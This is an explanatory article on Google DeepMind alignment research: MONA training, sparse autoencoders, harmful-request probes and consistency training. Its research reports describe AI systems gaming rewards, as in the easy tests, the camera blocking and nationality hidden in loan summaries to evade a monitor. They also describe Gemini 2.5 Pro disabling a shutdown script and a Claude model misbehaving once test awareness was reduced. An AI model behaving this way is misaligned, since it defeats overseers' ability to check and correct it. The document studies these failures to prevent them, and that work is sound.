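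A reader of the December 2024 post rejected that last argument, saying that people give different answers in different contexts and, when asked about an answer, may disagree with it or even prefer the result of a process that involves no people. The reader also expected AI to become good at predicting human behaviour in new situations, and concluded that no safety plan should assume AI will stay ignorant of what people want.

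The objection to treating human ratings as the final standard is a good one. On a hard moral question, someone has to decide which of a person's conflicting answers counts, and more ratings won't settle that. But the objection doesn't affect the argument about sabotage, because an AI that predicts people perfectly could still lie about what it predicts. The fact-checking study mostly avoids the issue by using trained checkers as its standard. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that moral reasoning may already lack such a standard, and that experts who can check the most capable systems will get harder to find.

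Some of the researchers have since left Google DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit that continues this work. They left because they wanted to do it at a larger scale than they could inside the company. Sampura has an initial grant of $11 million from the funder Coefficient Giving and is hiring in London. The founders want to spend the first six months building better judges, which may be people, AI systems or a combination. They expect that for many years people will have useful strengths that AI lacks.

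### MONA: training without long-term rewards

Better oversight helps only if the overseer can recognise bad behaviour. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a training method for cases where the overseer might miss it.

MONA is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action gets a high reward. Multi-step reward hacking requires at least two actions that work together, such as an early action that disables the check that would have caught a later one.

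Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it gives early actions credit for later rewards. In situation sᵢ, it trains the model to choose the action a that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γ · r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² · r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

Here r is the reward, E stands for the expected value, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. Myopic training drops everything after the first term and maximises only

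r(sᵢ, a)

A model trained this way has no incentive to set up a future hack, but it may also have no incentive to do useful preparation. MONA therefore adds an approval reward, so that the model maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The model can still learn long plans, but only from steps that look useful to the overseer in advance.

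### The coding experiment

In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The code's score was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

One of the problems asks for a program that returns "True" if a triangle has at least two equal sides and "False" otherwise. A model can cheat by writing ten tests that all use such triangles. Every test is correct, but a program that always returns "True" passes them all.

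The test score has a weight of 0.1 and the code score a weight of 1. Suppose the model's honest code would pass seven out of ten varied tests. Ignoring the smaller terms, varied tests then earn 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and easy tests earn 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so ordinary training favours easy tests. MONA bases the reward for the first step only on the test score, which is 0.1 either way. This removes the model's reason to stop writing varied tests, although it doesn't reward the model for writing them.

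Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. Code from ordinary training scored higher than MONA's on the model's own tests, but did badly on separate, high-quality tests, where MONA's code did better. Both methods used the same feedback, and under both the model sometimes tried the cheat during training, so the difference came from whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

The experiment was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already so good at these problems that the team had to tell it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They also designed the task so that cheating would be easy to see.

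### Loans and a blocked camera

In the second experiment, on hidden reasoning, a model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on it from the summary alone. The team made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for one nationality than for the other. It scored almost perfectly without alerting the monitor. With MONA, it reached about 70%, the best possible result without using nationality.

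In one run the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid it. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model tended not to mention nationality before this training. If so, a model can learn to conceal its reasoning even when it isn't penalised for being open.

The third experiment used a grid world in which an agent is meant to push only one box into a hole. A camera ends the game once it detects a box going in, so the agent can get more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but fully myopic agents didn't.

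### What counts as approval

MONA works only if approval depends on how good an action looks beforehand. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the team used the result as the approval reward. The model learned to pass the applicant's nationality to that copy, and the hack returned. If approval comes from observing the full real outcome, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

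Heath (2026), an independent researcher, followed this up in the grid world in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath first checked the team's released data. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with perfect approval led to none and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best run again had no hacking, but it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

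Heath blames too little training, which is plausible because that run had 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The short training also means the absence of hacking shows very little, since an agent that usually fails at the task may not be competent enough to cheat. It is still unknown whether imperfect approval is safe with a capable agent.

### Limits and use

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In the coding task, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. The length penalty discouraged this. The model also has an incentive to make each action look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue in their blog post that single actions are easier to judge and usually less dangerous than long plans. Developers would have to keep each step small enough for this to be true.

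The method is also not guaranteed to work. A series of steps that each look good could still end in a hack, or a model could pursue a long-term goal it picked up in some other way, even without being rewarded for it.

MONA may also reduce performance. In a 2016 match, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. In theory, MONA can match the best possible policy if approval is perfect, and it can do at least as well as an expert if approval of each action is based on how well that expert could expect to do afterwards. Real overseers will be less reliable, and the method gives up good plans that they can't understand along with the bad ones.

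For these reasons Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They preferred to improve monitoring and fix hacks as they appeared, except perhaps where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable. Shah added in the comments that there wasn't much serious reward hacking yet. The method may be hard to adopt later, because a company would see the loss in measured performance immediately but might never see the hacks it had avoided.

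One reader asked how MONA would work for an agent that uses a computer, and worried that the agent would learn to impress the overseer without getting anything done. Shah expected the agent to be inefficient, sometimes clicking the wrong link and going back, and suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each click. Another reader wanted to see MONA tested on tasks that hadn't been chosen for being easy to hack. Shah wanted this too, but said the core team had moved on to other work.

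## Experiments on the inside of language models

Interpretability, another of the team's three bets, works with a model's activations, whereas debate, rater assistance and MONA work with what the model writes or does. Neel Nanda leads the group that does this research, and in 2024 the group spent much of its time on a tool called the sparse autoencoder.

Activations are hard to interpret because a single number in the list usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. Researchers suspect that a model represents each concept as a pattern across the whole list, and that only a few of these patterns are present at any point in a text. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to find these patterns from the activations, without a predefined set of concepts.

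Its encoder turns the activations x into f(x), a list of strengths with one entry for each latent in the dictionary. Nearly all the entries are zero. Its decoder multiplies each latent's pattern by its strength and adds up the results, which should come out close to x. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained their autoencoders to minimise

‖x − (W · f(x) + b)‖² + λ · ‖f(x)‖₀

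Here W contains the latents' patterns and b is a fixed offset, so the first term is the error in the reconstruction. The second term counts the latents with a strength above zero, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Without this penalty, an autoencoder could use thousands of latents at once and rebuild x accurately even if no single latent meant anything.

Researchers work out what a latent stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. In a demonstration for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), phrases such as "Nigerian Prince" and "spot a scam" activate a latent labeled as online scams and fraudulent emails.

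If every latent were this clear, researchers could translate any activation into a short list of concepts. That possibility drew Nanda's team to the method, according to Google DeepMind's December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lieberum and colleagues hoped the method would eventually help fix hallucinations, explain unexpected behaviour and prevent deception by autonomous AI agents.

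### Gemma Scope

On 31 July 2024 the team released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. It covers every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, with separate autoencoders for three places in each layer. It also covers three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Most of the autoencoders are for base models, which have not been trained as assistants. A smaller set covers three layers of the 9-billion-parameter chat model.

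The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. Training the autoencoders took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, or roughly 22 million gigabytes.

Researchers need autoencoders for every layer of a model to follow a computation from one layer to the next. Earlier work on modern models had mostly covered a single layer, often in a model that outsiders couldn't access. Few researchers outside the large companies could afford to train the full set, so the DeepMind team released its autoencoders for free.

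Researchers had not agreed on how to evaluate autoencoders. Lieberum and colleagues mainly measured how much worse the language model predicted text when its activations were replaced with the autoencoder's reconstructions, for a given number of active latents. A good score on this measure doesn't show that the latents are useful.

### The test on harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a comparison between sparse autoencoders and linear probes, which are much simpler. A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples of one property. It multiplies each number in the activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. The property in this test was harmful intent in a user's prompt to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

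A linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. The team expected that a probe limited to one or a few latents would have to rely on real concepts such as danger or violence, and would therefore do better out of distribution.

The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 out-of-distribution ones, which came from different datasets and included different jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). Some prompts contained harmful text but asked the model to do something innocent with it, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting alarming words. The team labelled harmful prompts as harmful whether or not the model refused them.

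The team measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1. The linear probe reached 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on out-of-distribution data.

Probes on a single latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind. But they were clearly worse out of distribution, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

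One possible reason was that the autoencoders had been trained on too little conversation. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. On familiar kinds of prompts, this probe scored only 0.0018 below a probe on the original activations. On unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) prompts, the gap was 0.048, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned autoencoder. The reconstruction was therefore missing information that matters mostly on unfamiliar prompts, where a safety monitor most needs it.

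The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing flaws in the data. In an early run, one of the latents that best separated the two kinds of prompts seemed to represent question marks. The team checked the data and found that the harmless set contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. They fixed this and similar flaws before the final comparison, so part of the linear probe's score may be due to the autoencoders. The team might never have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, although other researchers found such flaws by checking which ordinary texts a linear probe scores highest.

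### The decision and the objections to it

After these results, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. One failed task would not have justified this, but other researchers had found similar problems when they used the method to detect deception, remove knowledge from a model or steer its behaviour. Smith and colleagues argued that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple alternatives. They still recommended the method for exploring puzzling behaviour, but suspected that the field had invested too much in it.

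The researchers couldn't say why the latents had failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder wouldn't isolate it. Or current autoencoders may learn some concepts badly and miss others, which better training might fix.

One reader thought the test was unfair to sparse autoencoders. They are interesting because they might reveal the concepts a model itself uses, but the team had started with a human concept and labelled examples of it, which is the situation linear probes are designed for. The model's concept of harm might also differ slightly from the one in the datasets, so a latent could capture the model's concept perfectly and still score badly. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

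Smith and colleagues had expected linear probes to do better on familiar data, and chose unfamiliar data because they thought latents would have an advantage there. By the time they published, they were no longer sure that even an ideal autoencoder should outperform probes. But they wrote that safety work needs concepts like harmful intent, so a tool that doesn't isolate them has a serious problem. The reader's test would be a better way to find out whether latents match the model's own concepts, but the team's test is more relevant to a developer choosing a monitor.

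Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to the standard the team was using. He accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's computations should be disappointed. But he had always treated sparse autoencoders as a fancy way of grouping activations, and he thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague understanding should be useful already. A member of the team largely agreed with this description and thought the method could suggest hypotheses. But the team member also thought that supervised methods would probably work better once researchers had a hypothesis, and that it was unclear whether autoencoders were even the best way to find one.

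Marks instead saw most of the value in cases where researchers know what is wrong but have no data that isolates it. In one experiment, his group removed a classifier's reliance on gender without any examples labelled by gender. Marks conceded that deleting certain words also worked well there. Another commenter doubted that the problem would come up often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. But Nanda's team later worked on a version of this problem, in which a capable model may notice hints that it is in training and developers may be unable to remove all those hints from the data.

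### Stronger baselines and random latents

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on autoencoder latents with ordinary probes on many more datasets and under difficult conditions. On average, the probes on latents did worse. Combining both kinds didn't consistently beat a combination of ordinary probes. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recall being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared whenever they built a stronger baseline. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote the probing study, so it isn't independent of the team's own work, though its lead authors had wanted the autoencoders to do better.

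Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual measures of autoencoder quality are meaningful. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known patterns, some common and some rare, to check which ones an autoencoder recovered. Three of the four designs they tested, including the one used in Gemma Scope, recovered only 7 to 9% of the patterns, almost all of them common, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth design recovered 43% of the patterns.

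They then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts of the autoencoders random, or close to their random starting values. These autoencoders did almost as well as normal ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how easy the latents were to interpret, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model.

This is a strong argument against the measures, but it doesn't prove that normal autoencoders learn nothing, because the partly random autoencoders still learned from the data in their other parts. Korznikov and colleagues also used only 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each autoencoder, while Gemma Scope used at least 4 billion.

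### Probes in Gemini

On the positive side, the March 2025 experiment showed that a linear probe, which takes little compute, could detect harmful requests well. Google has since put probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind this, which focused on requests for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to distinguish from legitimate questions from programmers and security staff, and a monitor that blocks too many legitimate questions is a nuisance.

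A second language model can do the monitoring, but may double the cost of running the first. A probe adds very little cost because it uses activations the first model already computes. The best probes monitored about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones to Flash worked better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margin of error is wide.

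Probes trained only on short prompts did badly on long ones. An ordinary linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so one harmful passage in a long document hardly changes the result. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so Kramár and colleagues instead designed probes that use the highest score anywhere in the prompt, which largely solved the problem. The problem had not shown up in the near-perfect result from March 2025 because Smith and colleagues had avoided long jailbreaks to keep their experiments fast.

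The new probes don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting their prompts to evade them. They are one layer of protection. Putting them into a product takes time because the change affects many parts of Google's systems. Shah and Farquhar credit the Frontier Safety Framework with getting such work started well before Google needed it.

### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 Nanda's team named its new approach "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing a problem that matters for AGI safety, finding a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first. Google DeepMind admits to "significant tactical errors" in the earlier work on sparse autoencoders. The team had spent months improving the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity without learning what a better score would be useful for.

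Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment in the company's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers reduced this awareness with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to or subtracted from a model's activations to change its behaviour. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

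Sometimes the simplest method is to read a model's written reasoning rather than study its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team found from its reasoning that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

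A critic in the comments objected that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Others replied that small improvements can reduce risk substantially, and that most progress happens this way. The team leaves room for curiosity but aims to know within about two weeks whether an idea is working. That limit is sensible for finding useful tools, but it would probably end the kind of project the critic had in mind.

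The team also kept making sparse autoencoders for others to use. Gemma Scope 2, released on 19 December 2025, covers every layer of all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It required about 110 petabytes of storage, and its tools have more than a trillion parameters in total. It focuses more on chat models than the first release did, and uses newer training methods meant to fix some known flaws in the latents. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team says it still hopes the tools will be useful to others, even though it has given fundamental research on them less priority. This is consistent with its view that autoencoders are good for exploration, which is fairly cheap once someone has paid to train them.

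### Steering and consistency training

Google DeepMind had already found that prompting, a simpler method, could outperform steering vectors. In January 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja reported on BIDPO, which trains a vector to make correct answers more likely when it is added to the model's activations and less likely when it is subtracted. They used 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised the score by 16 percentage points, compared with 4 for putting the same questions and answers in the prompt. After an update to Gemini 1.5, the vector reached 92.6% but prompting reached 95%, and the project ended. The vector had also seemed to help on a second test, but the team discovered that the test's labels were reversed.

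Turner later co-wrote *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025). In consistency training, a model first answers a plain prompt. The researchers then add a jailbreak or a user's mistaken opinion to the prompt and train the model to give the same answer as before. In a second version, they train it to have the same activations instead. Both versions made models less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with a user who is wrong. Gemma 3 4B went from resisting the wrong suggestion 62% of the time to about 74% with either version. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already resisted 86% of the time, improved only slightly.

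Training on answers worked far better against jailbreaks. It cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test, while training on activations reduced it only to 52.2%. But the model trained on answers also refused more harmless requests. On a set of 105 harmless requests that looked harmful, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%, while the model trained on activations answered 95.2%. Irpan and colleagues expect adding examples of harmless requests to the training would fix this, but they didn't test it. The method also needs a model that already responds well to the plain prompt, since otherwise the model would learn to be consistently unsafe.
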